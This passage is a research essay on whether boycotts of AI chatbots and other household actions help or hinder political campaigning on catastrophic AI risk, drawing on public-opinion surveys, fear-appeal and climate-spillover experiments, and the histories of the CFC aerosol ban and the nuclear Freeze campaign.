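The second survey asked about AI in general, while Pew's figure covers only chatbots, and the two sampled different populations. If three quarters of American workers had to use AI every week, it would be odd for only 38% to use a chatbot at work. The 75% is probably too high for the United States, but it suggests that many people's employers tell them to use AI.

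The artists' experience was more mixed. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, about a third of artists said their bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI, about a third said they discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. The pressure to use it fell mostly on people with formal jobs at companies. One animator said the encouragement was so strong that it "feels mandatory", and another artist's boss told employees they needed to embrace AI if they wanted a future at the company.

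Artists who refuse to use AI may still have to work with it. Some clients send them AI-generated images as a starting point, and one graphic designer avoids updating Photoshop and keeps turning off its new features. An office worker who cancels ChatGPT at home is in a similar position if their employer buys it for everyone. They can refuse to pay for AI themselves, but they can't avoid adding to the demand for it without risking their job.

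### Whether people feel in control

This may be part of why so many people feel that they can't control AI. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* finds that a majority of Americans think they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. A news report on the findings, *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*, puts that share at 57% and the share who want more control at 61%.

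The 57% doesn't measure self-efficacy or response efficacy for any action against catastrophic AI risk, because the question is about how much say people have in whether AI is used in their lives. Someone who can't stop their bank from using AI may still believe that a letter to their senator could help to prevent a catastrophe, and someone who finds it easy to avoid AI may think that nothing they do will affect what OpenAI builds.

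Other surveys measure what people want rather than what they think they can do. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss people in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023, after ChatGPT's release. They asked who should make decisions in situations where organisations might use AI. Support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI unacceptable rose from 23% to 30%.

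Trust in government is more relevant, because most AI campaigns ask people to write to politicians. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), which also describes Pew's February survey, reports that 67% of Americans don't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% don't trust the companies. People who expect officials to fail have less reason to write to them, but distrust can also motivate people to write if they conclude that politicians will act only under pressure.

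British evidence suggests that people can feel excluded and still take AI into account when they vote. *UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, quotes Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, who said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." The researchers also find that views on AI increasingly affect how people vote. The people who feel excluded may not be the ones whose votes are affected, and voting with AI in mind takes much less effort than campaigning.

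The nearest climate figure comes from Masley, who says that 44% of Americans don't believe individual actions will have any effect on the climate. He doesn't give the exact question or the sample in the text. If the figure is about right, a large minority still doubts that such actions help after decades of advice on recycling and light bulbs. That counts against the hope that a household action for AI would by itself make people feel effective, although even more people might have been doubtful without the advice.

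The AI and climate surveys in the table asked different questions, so the gap between 57% and 44% doesn't mean that people feel less powerful about AI than about the climate.

| Issue | Question | Who answered | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | How much control do you have over whether AI is used in your life? (paraphrase) | US adults (Pew) | 57% said little or none | Control over exposure to AI |
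| AI | Do you trust the government to regulate AI? (paraphrase) | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 (Pew) | 67% said no | Confidence in government |
| Climate | Do individuals' actions affect the climate? (paraphrase) | Americans, sample not given (Masley) | 44% said no | Response efficacy |
| Climate | How easy would it be to change a habit, and how much would it help? (paraphrase) | 405 online workers and a US panel of 1,820 (Bostrom and colleagues) | People distinguished the two beliefs | Self-efficacy and response efficacy |
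| Climate | Have you contacted elected officials? (paraphrase) | Americans highly concerned about the climate (Latkin and colleagues) | 12% said yes | Civic action |

Pollsters could easily ask people who worry about AI the same kinds of questions that Bostrom and colleagues asked about the climate. They could ask how easy it would be to cancel a chatbot subscription or write to a legislator, and how much people think either would reduce the risk. Without these answers, a claim that people feel powerless over catastrophic AI risk is mostly a guess based on surveys about other topics.

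### The Seismic Foundation's research

The most detailed work on who might act on AI comes from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to push for responsible AI. Its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) uses its June 2025 survey in five countries to identify the five groups the foundation considers closest to taking civic action.

According to Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents saw 15 pairs of opposing statements and placed themselves somewhere between the two in each pair. A statistical model then sorted people with similar answers into 20 groups. The researchers picked out five groups whose members were more likely to take civic action and either worried about AI or had jobs exposed to it.

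Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of the groups to campaigners. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people across the five countries, are mostly educated white-collar workers who fear for their jobs. They protest much more often than the average person in their country and are avid users of AI. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, worry more about society than about their own jobs. They vote, sign petitions and care about climate change, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

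People in the first group are worried about AI and politically active, but they keep using it, which counts against the idea that non-use is the natural first step towards activism. However, the researchers chose the groups partly for their civic activity, so the results don't show that worrying about AI made anyone more political. People who protest about many things may simply be willing to protest about AI too.

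Concern about everyday harms was common in all five countries. Among respondents, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Concern about losing control of AI was about as common, so when extinction messages did poorly in the later message test, it probably wasn't because people found the danger absurd.

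That test covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, with three messages on each. Each person judged 15 random sets of four, so they saw each message about three times.

Existential risk came last overall but did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had middling results and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Catastrophic AI risk includes such weapons too, because they could cause mass death. The public may be more willing to act on that risk when the danger is familiar, like a weapon, than when it is AI itself.

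The ranking is only indirect evidence about household actions, because nobody in the test received a real petition and the researchers didn't vary whether a message came with something to do at home. If having a personal remedy explained the ranking, mental health should have done well, since anyone can stop confiding in a chatbot. But it was one of the three weakest themes, and did worse than weapons of mass destruction, which a household can do nothing about. One unpopular message lowered the mental health score, but people chose the theme's other two messages as worst about as often as best.

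The focus groups are harder to interpret. For participants who feared for their jobs, retraining may have taken the place of political action, but retraining also protects the person who does it. A worker who learns a safer trade has dealt with at least part of their own problem, whereas a person who recycles is still exposed to the same climate. Retraining may therefore reduce the urge to do more in a way that recycling doesn't.

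It is also possible that retraining did not replace political action. Many people saw their careers as their own responsibility long before chatbots existed, and might not have turned to politics even if they had been unable to retrain.

The message test makes a strong version of the replacement story unlikely. Jobs were the theme on which people most clearly had a personal remedy, and also the theme that did best as a prompt to sign a petition or contact a representative. Both findings make sense if worried workers don't think of politics on their own but will consider it when someone suggests it. Having a personal remedy would then be a smaller obstacle to political action than not being asked. This fits the climate survey in which half of the inactive respondents said nobody had asked them.

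### Low awareness as another explanation

Many people may do nothing about extinction from AI because the idea has never occurred to them. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and counts them as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers. The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its latest survey.

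The group calls its method rough. It surveyed 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and some didn't take the questions seriously. With 300 people, chance alone could move the latest figure by about five percentage points either way. Someone who has heard a lot about AI risk but thinks war, disease and asteroids are more likely to cause extinction would also count as unaware. Another person might put AI third on the list and still consider extinction almost impossible.

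Even so, about three quarters of respondents didn't think of AI when asked about extinction. People who don't connect AI with extinction can't be discouraged by having no way to act on that risk. Their inaction would look the same to a campaigner as that of someone who had thought hard about the risk and given up.

Search data show a similar lack of attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low worldwide, apart from peaks such as the one in May 2023, when many AI experts signed a statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicides linked to chatbots. News of a teenager's death seems to have prompted more interest in regulation than years of warnings about extinction. The researchers caution that searches are volatile and may not lead to lasting action.

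AI ranked higher in a large poll a year after Seismic's survey, which had placed it below war, climate change and unemployment. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Public First, a British research firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Part of the change may be because the surveys covered different countries and Public First asked about the next five years. People who rank AI highly may also be thinking of their jobs.

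If low awareness has been the main obstacle, civic action on extinction risk should increase as more people hear about it, even if nobody invents a household action. But awareness could rise while most of the newly aware do nothing if the obstacle is the lack of a household action. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys track only awareness. They would be more useful if they also recorded whether each respondent had written to a politician, signed a petition or given up an AI product because of the risk.

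## Experiments on household actions and political support

Nearly all the experiments relevant to the claims about disengagement and politics concern health or the climate, so their results apply to AI only by analogy.

### Danger control and fear control

The disengagement claim resembles an older theory about health warnings. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to predict when a frightening message makes people act and when it makes them disengage. Researchers call such messages fear appeals. A typical example is a leaflet that tells smokers they are likely to get lung cancer and should quit.

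In Witte's model, people first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether they could do what the message recommends (self-efficacy) and whether doing it would help (response efficacy).

People who are confident on both counts try to deal with the danger ("danger control"), for example by finding out more or booking a vaccination. People who are frightened but lack that confidence try to manage their fear instead ("fear control"). *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a study of college students, lists avoidance, playing down the threat and rejecting the message as forms of fear control. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who decides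 that they can text safely, and so feels better without driving any differently.

On this model, a person who hears that AI could kill everyone, and can think of nothing to do about it, may stop reading about the subject or decide that the experts are exaggerating. To a campaigner, that person would seem to agree and then go about their day. However, the model does not require a household action. Writing to a legislator would do just as well if people thought it would work.

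### Whether fear backfires without an action

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested the model with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier experiments. It covered 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. In each experiment, some people saw a frightening message while others saw a milder one or none, and the researchers measured attitudes, intentions, behaviour or some mixture.

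Fear appeals worked on average. People who saw one scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on these measures than the comparison group, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of that group.

The effect was larger when the message included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can carry out the action, that it will help, or both. It was 0.43 in the 92 samples with such a statement and 0.21 in the 154 without. This supports a weak version of the theory, in which efficacy statements make fear appeals work better.

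The strong version predicts that frightening people without an efficacy statement backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of messages without one was 0.13 to 0.29, entirely above zero. If the same were true of AI, warning people about extinction without an efficacy statement would still persuade a few of them, but would be roughly half as effective as warning them with one.

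The results behind the average vary widely. In an antismoking experiment by Wong and Cappella, the frightening message had no effect on intentions when it included little to build confidence (−0.01) and a large effect when it included more (0.81). Each figure comes from nearly 280 people. In an exercise experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, fear worked best with no efficacy statement (1.42) and did not work with a statement about self-efficacy alone (−0.11). Those estimates are very imprecise because each comparison had only 40 people.

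A message can leave out the efficacy statement and still recommend an action people know well, such as brushing their teeth to prevent decay. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that people rely on their own experience and beliefs when a message doesn't mention efficacy. Nobody has any experience of preventing human extinction, so a warning about AI without an efficacy statement may leave people feeling much more helpless than a similar warning about smoking.

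In this research, the closest equivalent to AI risk is a message telling people that the action is difficult and doesn't work. Only eight of the 158 comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis tested such messages, with 543 people in total. The messages did no significant harm, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule harm out. Researchers have probably run so few of these experiments because they consider it unethical to convince people that they can't protect themselves. So the predicted backfire has little support, but researchers have hardly tested it under the conditions that most resemble AI risk.

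### Telling people that an action works

Bigsby and Albarracín also separated the two kinds of efficacy, which Tannenbaum and colleagues had counted together. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 with a statement that the recommended action works and 0.18 without one. A statement that people could carry out the action made no clear difference (0.29 with it and 0.31 without). These figures cover intentions and behaviour but not attitudes.

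The meta-analysis also included 19 comparisons in which researchers had varied the efficacy information within a single experiment. Adding information about response efficacy alone had an effect of 0.73, and adding information about both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an effect of 0.81, a difference that could easily be chance. But only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy information separately, so the effect of that information alone is still largely unknown.

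AI campaigns mostly advertise how quick their actions are, which is a message about self-efficacy. If the health results carry over, the campaigns should spend more time explaining why a letter to a senator would do any good. Bigsby and Albarracín advise people who write fear appeals to always state that the action works. That advice is easy to follow for a tetanus vaccine, but nobody has the evidence to give a comparable assurance about a letter on AI or a cancelled chatbot subscription.

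Another difference is that a tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, whether or not others get it, while one person's letter, like one person's decision to stop flying, barely changes that person's own danger. About 80% of the messages in both meta-analyses concerned health, where many of the recommended actions protect the person who takes them.

Fear appeals seem weaker when the action mostly helps other people. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, the 11 comparisons on environmental and social concerns had an average effect of 0.06, the smallest of any topic. But messages about dental hygiene had an average effect of just 0.10, even though brushing your teeth protects only you, so something else must explain at least some of the weak results.

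Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended doing something once (0.43) than when they recommended doing it repeatedly (0.21). Emailing a legislator or cancelling a subscription takes one decision, whereas a vegetarian has to keep choosing not to eat meat. But a person who cancels ChatGPT also has to stay away from it, which may be hard if they have come to rely on it.

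The other result bears on a suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that extinction messages do badly partly because people don't like to think about dying. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, fear appeals that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. The confidence intervals just overlap, so this is only weak evidence that mentioning death weakens a message, and it doesn't show that people reject the message as a result.

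Most of this research also relies on what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, includes only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated when it included a fear appeal. An AI campaign could make the same mistake if it judged its warnings by how many people promised to write to their senator rather than how many wrote.

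### Household actions and support for climate policy

If the politics claim is right, giving people a household action to take should reduce their political support or activity. Climate researchers have tested this in several ways, and some of their results are consistent with it.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, many people in Japan cut their electricity use. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people there. He asked a randomly selected group to report what they had done to save energy. This group was then less likely than the others to support a tax increase on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more.

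Werfel attributes this to a sense that people had already made enough progress. Listing their own efforts seemed to make participants see individual action as more important relative to government regulation, and energy and the environment as less pressing. The experiment measured only how remembering household actions affected policy support, and taking those actions might have a different effect.

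Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, found something similar in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, they surveyed 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks" (small rural properties). Owners who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste to help the climate were less supportive of national climate policy for agriculture than owners who hadn't. Support for policies to protect biodiversity fell less, so the owners had not just turned against government policy in general.

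Six experiments published in 2019, with about 4,400 participants in total, tested a slightly different kind of substitution. The researchers described a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge", economists' term for a gentle policy. The nudge would require electricity companies to put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined they were policymakers and chose what to implement.

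In an experiment with 201 people, 70% chose a carbon tax when the alternative was to do nothing. When they could also choose a nudge, only 55% chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge. In a larger experiment, which stressed the cost of the tax, support fell from 45% to 26%. In two other comparisons, support fell by about eight percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

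The researchers also tested whether people disliked passing two policies at once. When they replaced the green nudge with one that enrolled employees in a pension plan, support for the carbon tax stayed at 44%. So people seemed to give up the tax only when the easier policy dealt with the same problem. People with policy expertise showed the same effect. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the tax if asked about it first, but only 59% did if asked about the nudge first.

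These experiments are weaker evidence for the politics claim than they first appear, because participants took no action at home. Both options were government policies, and the nudge would save households from having to choose an energy plan. The results show that an easy remedy can reduce support for a costly one, but giving up meat or ChatGPT may not count as an easy remedy in this sense.

Danielle Goldwert and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the claim in *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*. They taught some of their nearly 4,000 American participants which household actions do most for the climate. One group guessed the ranking and then got feedback, while another read the answers. Both groups committed to more effective household actions than participants who weren't taught the ranking, but they became less willing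 to commit to collective actions such as voting and marching.

Teaching people which household actions work improved their choices at home but somewhat reduced their commitment to political action, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct the public's overconfidence in recycling. That commitment was only stated in a survey, and nobody knows how many people would have marched anyway.

### Telling people what to do

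Asking people to change their habits can also make them less willing to act, both at home and politically. In *Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland, 2020), 1,915 people recruited online read messages that called for either voluntary changes in behaviour or new laws. Those who read recommendations to change their own behaviour became less willing to reduce their emissions and to support candidates who favoured climate action. They also trusted climate scientists less and were less likely to believe that climate change was speeding up. Attributing the message to a "climate scientist" made no difference.

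The fall in political support doesn't fit well with the claim that household action replaces political action. If it had, people should have become more willing to change their habits, but they resisted the whole message. Psychologists call this "reactance", an angry response to the feeling that someone is limiting one's freedom.

According to Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance*, Bilfinger and colleagues (2026) found that people felt their freedom was threatened more by appeals to change their own behaviour than by messages about political measures. People who feel this way look for reasons the message is wrong and may question the sender's credibility. That could explain why Palm and colleagues' participants lost trust in scientists as well as interest in saving energy.

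Setting an example may cause less resentment than giving instructions. Grist, an environmental news site, credits Greta Thunberg with spreading the idea of flight shame by sailing across the Atlantic rather than shaming people who fly. She was also asking governments to do much more, so we can't tell from her case which part of her message worked.

### Evidence that household actions do no harm

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) report in *Moderating spillover* that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could even increase it. It reduced support only when the policies seemed to put costs on individuals rather than on industry, and even then only with some kinds of reflection.

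*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki et al., 2019) combined 77 effects from 22 studies. Encouraging one environmental behaviour raised people's intentions to adopt others by about 0.17 standard deviations. The average effects on behaviour and on policy support were very slightly negative, but too small to matter much.

An average near zero could mean that there is little spillover onto policy support, or that positive and negative effects cancel out. The second seems more likely because some individual results are clear. Even climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy*, an account of Werfel's study, mentions other research in which individual action increased support for government policy.

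The table compares these studies, all of which concern the climate or the environment.

| Study | Participants | What differed between groups | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werfel | Over 14,000 people in Japan | Reporting one's own energy saving | Policy support | Lower |
| Knook and colleagues | 1,846 rural property owners in New Zealand | Reading about the importance of individual action | Policy support | Lower for climate policy |
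| Carbon tax experiments | About 4,400 people | Having a green nudge as an alternative, or hearing about it first | Policy support | Lower by 8 to 19 percentage points |
| Palm and colleagues | 1,915 people recruited online | Reading recommendations to change behaviour | Willingness to act at home and to support candidates | Both lower |
| Goldwert and colleagues | Nearly 4,000 Americans | Learning which household actions do most | Commitments to household and collective action | More effective household choices, less collective action |
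| Sparkman, Attari and Weber | Survey participants | Thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour | Policy support | Rarely lower, sometimes higher |
| Maki and colleagues | 22 studies | Encouraging one environmental behaviour | Intentions, behaviour and policy support | Intentions slightly higher, the others almost unchanged |

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Stating an intention takes little effort, and a person who has just agreed to recycle may readily say that they will also take shorter showers. This could explain why Maki and colleagues found positive spillover for intentions but not for behaviour. Support for a carbon tax is also only an answer to a survey question, but the question reminds people of the tax's cost, which gives them a reason to look for an excuse not to support it.

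None of the experiments in the table tracked whether people voted or protested. The politics claim is about civic action, and supporting a policy in a survey is very different from writing to a legislator about it. Someone whose support for a carbon tax fell slightly may never have been likely to campaign for one.

Political support also depends on whether people think the household action is enough. Werfel argues that support falls because people believe they are already making progress. The last of the carbon tax experiments supports this. In it, some people learned how little the green nudge would achieve. Of these people, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who heard about the nudge without the warning. About four in five people in each group still supported the nudge.

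Campaigners may therefore be able to recommend a small step without losing support for a larger one, if they are honest about how small it is. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting household behaviours as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. This framing gives someone who insulates their home a reason to ask what else is needed.

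Who pays for the policy probably also matters. Drivers and homeowners would notice a carbon tax, so believing they have already done their share gives them a convenient reason to oppose it. In the carbon tax experiments, telling people that the revenue could reduce other taxes raised support to 73%, about as much as telling them that the nudge was weak. Sparkman, Attari and Weber's finding that the costs had to fall on individuals also supports this explanation.

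A household action can also change how people see themselves. Heather Barnes Truelove and colleagues argue in *Positive and negative spillover of pro-environmental behavior* (2014) that people's reasons for an action affect what they do next. Someone who recycles out of guilt may feel that they have done their part and do less afterwards, while someone who recycles because they consider themselves an environmentalist may feel obliged to act like one elsewhere, including when they vote.

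The identity explanation is plausible, but any effect of identity is hard to separate from existing differences between people who take part and people who don't. Committed environmentalists would probably recycle and vote for green candidates even if nobody had ever asked them to recycle. Experiments address this by randomly choosing who gets the request, but a few minutes of reflection in a survey may be too little to give anyone a new identity.

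### Experiments with people worried about AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people worried about AI different actions to take and then compares what they do, although a small or recent one may exist. The closest work on AI, such as the Seismic message test, measures beliefs or reactions to messages.

The survey at the Harvard talk, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, shows that a talk can change beliefs quickly. The audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and it rose most among those who knew least about the subject beforehand. These newcomers would be good participants in a test of the disengagement claim, since they have just become more worried and probably few have settled into a routine. But everyone heard the same talk, so the survey can't test the claim.

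The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) suggest how to measure the outcome. Participants talked with a chatbot for two to ten turns and could then sign a real petition with their own name and email address. One experiment compared eight ways of persuading people, including concrete evidence that individual actions lead to measurable results. The research tested how well AI persuades people, not how they respond to AI risk, but the same method could show whether people sign fewer petitions about AI after also being asked to cancel ChatGPT.

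### Which climate results could apply to an AI boycott

The sense of having done enough could carry over to AI risk. Many people already avoid chatbots, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. If a campaign told them that avoiding chatbots helps to prevent extinction, they could feel they had done enough without changing anything. This would closely resemble Werfel's experiment, in which people thought about energy they had already saved. Some might then see less need for a law on frontier models.

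On the other hand, people are less likely to believe that a boycott is enough when the danger comes from a few large companies with other customers and investors. Someone who insulates their house cuts their own emissions and can see the difference on the bill, but someone who cancels Claude will see Anthropic carry on as before. In two surveys, of 610 and 270 people, those who thought that others were doing too little for the environment were more likely to support environmental policy. People who give up AI and notice that hardly anyone has joined them might likewise be more likely to support AI regulation.

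The health experiments suggest that an action motivates people when they believe it works, but the more they believe in it, the more likely they may be to think they can stop there. This makes it hard to use a household action to keep people engaged. A campaign could try to avoid the problem by saying that cancelling a subscription helps a little and that only governments can do the rest. In the carbon tax experiments, telling participants that the small measure had a limited effect barely reduced their support for it. But they only had to approve of the measure, and people may be less willing to give up a useful chatbot if doing so helps only a little.

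The results on taxes probably apply less well to AI policy. A carbon tax raises the price of petrol and heating, whereas a limit on training the most advanced models would fall mainly on the companies that train them. Most people would lose future products they have never used. If household actions mainly reduce support for policies that cost individuals money, a boycott shouldn't much reduce support for such a limit. The risk would be greater for a policy that made today's chatbots more expensive or unavailable.

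Reactance could be worse for AI than for the climate, at least among people who depend on chatbots. A programmer whose employer expects them to use AI every day may resent a request to give it up and decide that the people warning about extinction are cranks. Palm and colleagues' results suggest that such a request could also lose the campaign votes and trust. Asking these people to support a law would be safer, because it doesn't tell them how to do their job.

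A boycott with public demands may have different effects from quietly giving up AI. It gives people a group to join and a target to pressure, so taking part may lead them to see themselves as campaigners. At least one supporter of the 2026 ChatGPT boycott also gathered signatures against a university's contract with OpenAI, but this is only one example, and that person may already have been an activist. Still, people who cancel as part of a campaign receive its later requests, which people who cancel alone may never get.

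A boycott could still be worthwhile for a campaign even if it displaced some political work. The number of letters to legislators depends on how many people stay engaged and what share of them write. Suppose 100 of 1,000 worried people stay engaged without a household action, and 40% of those write a letter, for a total of 40 letters. If the chance to join a boycott kept 150 people engaged but only 30% of them wrote, there would be 45 letters. The disengagement claim and the politics claim would both be right, and the campaign would still gain five letters.

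These numbers are invented, and the result reverses easily. If the boycott kept only 120 people engaged and 30% of them still wrote, the campaign would get 36 letters. If 50% more people are engaged, the share who write can fall by up to a third without reducing the number of letters. No experiment has measured either number for AI.

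## Movements with and without a household action

Experiments follow people for minutes or weeks, but it can take years to see whether worry about a hazard becomes a movement. Two American cases are useful because households had very different options. In the 1970s, people worried about the ozone layer could buy a roll-on deodorant instead of a spray, whereas people worried about nuclear war in the 1980s could do almost nothing at home to make it less likely. Neither case involved AI, so they show only what is possible with other hazards.

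### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published their theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Spray cans accounted for about half of the world's CFC consumption, and refrigerators and foams also contained the chemicals. The average American household had 30 to 40 spray cans, according to National Geographic (2013). The theory soon reached television, where a character in the sitcom *All in the Family* told his wife that her hair spray was a killer.

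Spray cans released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). This 41% fall came before the federal restrictions began in October 1978.

These figures measure gas, not purchases, so they fell when shoppers switched to roll-ons or when companies filled the same cans with a different gas. The recession of 1974–75 may also have reduced sales, and by late 1976 companies knew that a ban was coming.

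Manufacturers were divided over CFCs. SC Johnson, which sold household sprays, stopped using them in 1975. The company says it acted on the evidence, even though an industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study. Because it sold to households, it also had reason to worry about what its customers thought. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, defended them in newspaper advertisements and promised to stop making them only if reputable evidence showed they were harmful.

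That evidence came in 1976, when a National Research Council committee agreed that the gases deplete ozone. Americans kept using spray cans, only without CFCs, though TIME's *Ozone Alert* had warned that they might have to give up the cans. When the ban took effect, the EPA told consumers that they might not notice any difference, since many producers had already switched to other gases or to mechanical pumps.

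The substitutes were also cheap, and few household actions for the climate are as painless. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, the government expected the ban to cost the aerosol industry $169 million to $267 million a year for four years but to save consumers $58 million to $240 million.

Historians give consumers a fair amount of credit. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the later ozone treaty, does so in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, drawing on Benedick in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), writes that Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. That figure looks too high for the years before the ban, since the amount of CFCs from sprays fell by only 41% up to 1977, and some of that fall came from companies changing the propellant. Sunstein's main explanation for American policy is that protecting the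 ozone layer was a bargain for the United States, regardless of what consumers did.

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that opened for signature in 1987, controlled CFCs in all their main uses. EBSCO, a reference publisher, credits the American aerosol ban with making other countries more willing to discuss the problem. A household action can make political action easier. If shoppers' choices led companies to switch from CFCs early, fewer companies had a reason to fight the ban.

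But American interest in ozone faded after the 1978 ban, while world use of CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which gave the treaty negotiations new urgency. The politics claim might explain the earlier loss of interest, since people who had changed their deodorant may have felt they had done their part. But they could equally well have thought that the government had dealt with the problem.

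An AI boycott lacks the main advantage of the aerosol boycott, a harmless substitute, because people who give up one chatbot usually replace it with another. Shoppers wanted hairspray and deodorant that worked, and had no attachment to CFCs. Someone who replaced a CFC spray with a pump reduced the hazard even if they bought the pump from the same company.

The ozone case gives more reason to think people will respond to a forecast. Western Oregon University's *International Agreements on CFC Usage* points out that the bans of the late 1970s rested on Molina and Rowland's predictions, before anyone had measured any depletion. So Americans changed what they bought without first seeing the damage. However, the predicted harm included skin cancer, which people already understood and feared.

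### The nuclear Freeze

A family frightened of nuclear war in 1980 could build a shelter and stock it with tinned food, which might have helped them survive a war but could not prevent one. A few people refused to help pay for the weapons, including Raymond Hunthausen, the Catholic archbishop of Seattle, who withheld half his income tax in 1982. Withholding tax was illegal, but it was about as close as a household could get to cancelling an AI subscription.

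The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign instead asked Americans to support one political demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1980, 59 towns in Massachusetts voted for a freeze, according to Pace University's International Disarmament Institute. By March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings had done the same, the historian Lawrence Wittner reports in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

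On 12 June 1982, a crowd marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. Wittner estimates that nearly a million people took part, while Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* puts the number at about three quarters of a million. Even at the lower figure, it was the largest political rally in American history until then. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million American signatures to the US and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

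That autumn, voters in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on a freeze question. It passed in nine of the states and all but three of the local areas, which together covered about a third of the electorate. About 18 million people voted on it, 60% of them in favour, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group. Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) reports that national polls found over 70% support.

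A movement can attract millions of people without a household action, but it helps to give them something easy to do. A person who had already gone to vote for a governor could answer the nuclear freeze question on the ballot in a few seconds, without joining anything or even knowing that the campaign existed. An AI campaign's email form may take only a minute, but people have to find it first.

Many of these votes had no legal force. The New Jersey question, included in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a collection of historical documents, was nonbinding and passed in every county. People took part although their votes could not directly stop any missiles, and many probably hoped that officials in Washington would notice. This suggests that an action can attract people without having a clear, measurable effect like the tonnes of emissions saved by giving up a car.

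The Freeze never won its main demand. In August 1982, a freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives, 204 to 202. The House passed a weaker version in May 1983 but also approved money for the new MX missile that month, and the Senate did not pass the resolution. The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions supporting a freeze, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Freeze Movement*, but the United States and most of its Western allies voted against at least one of them.

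Historians generally accept that the campaign worried the White House, since internal documents show that Ronald Reagan's staff followed it closely. They disagree about how much it changed his policy. Reagan announced new arms reduction talks in May 1982, two months after the Vermont votes and a month before the New York rally. Wittner argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards arms control. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons for decades. Other historians give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985 and in 1987 signed the first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles.

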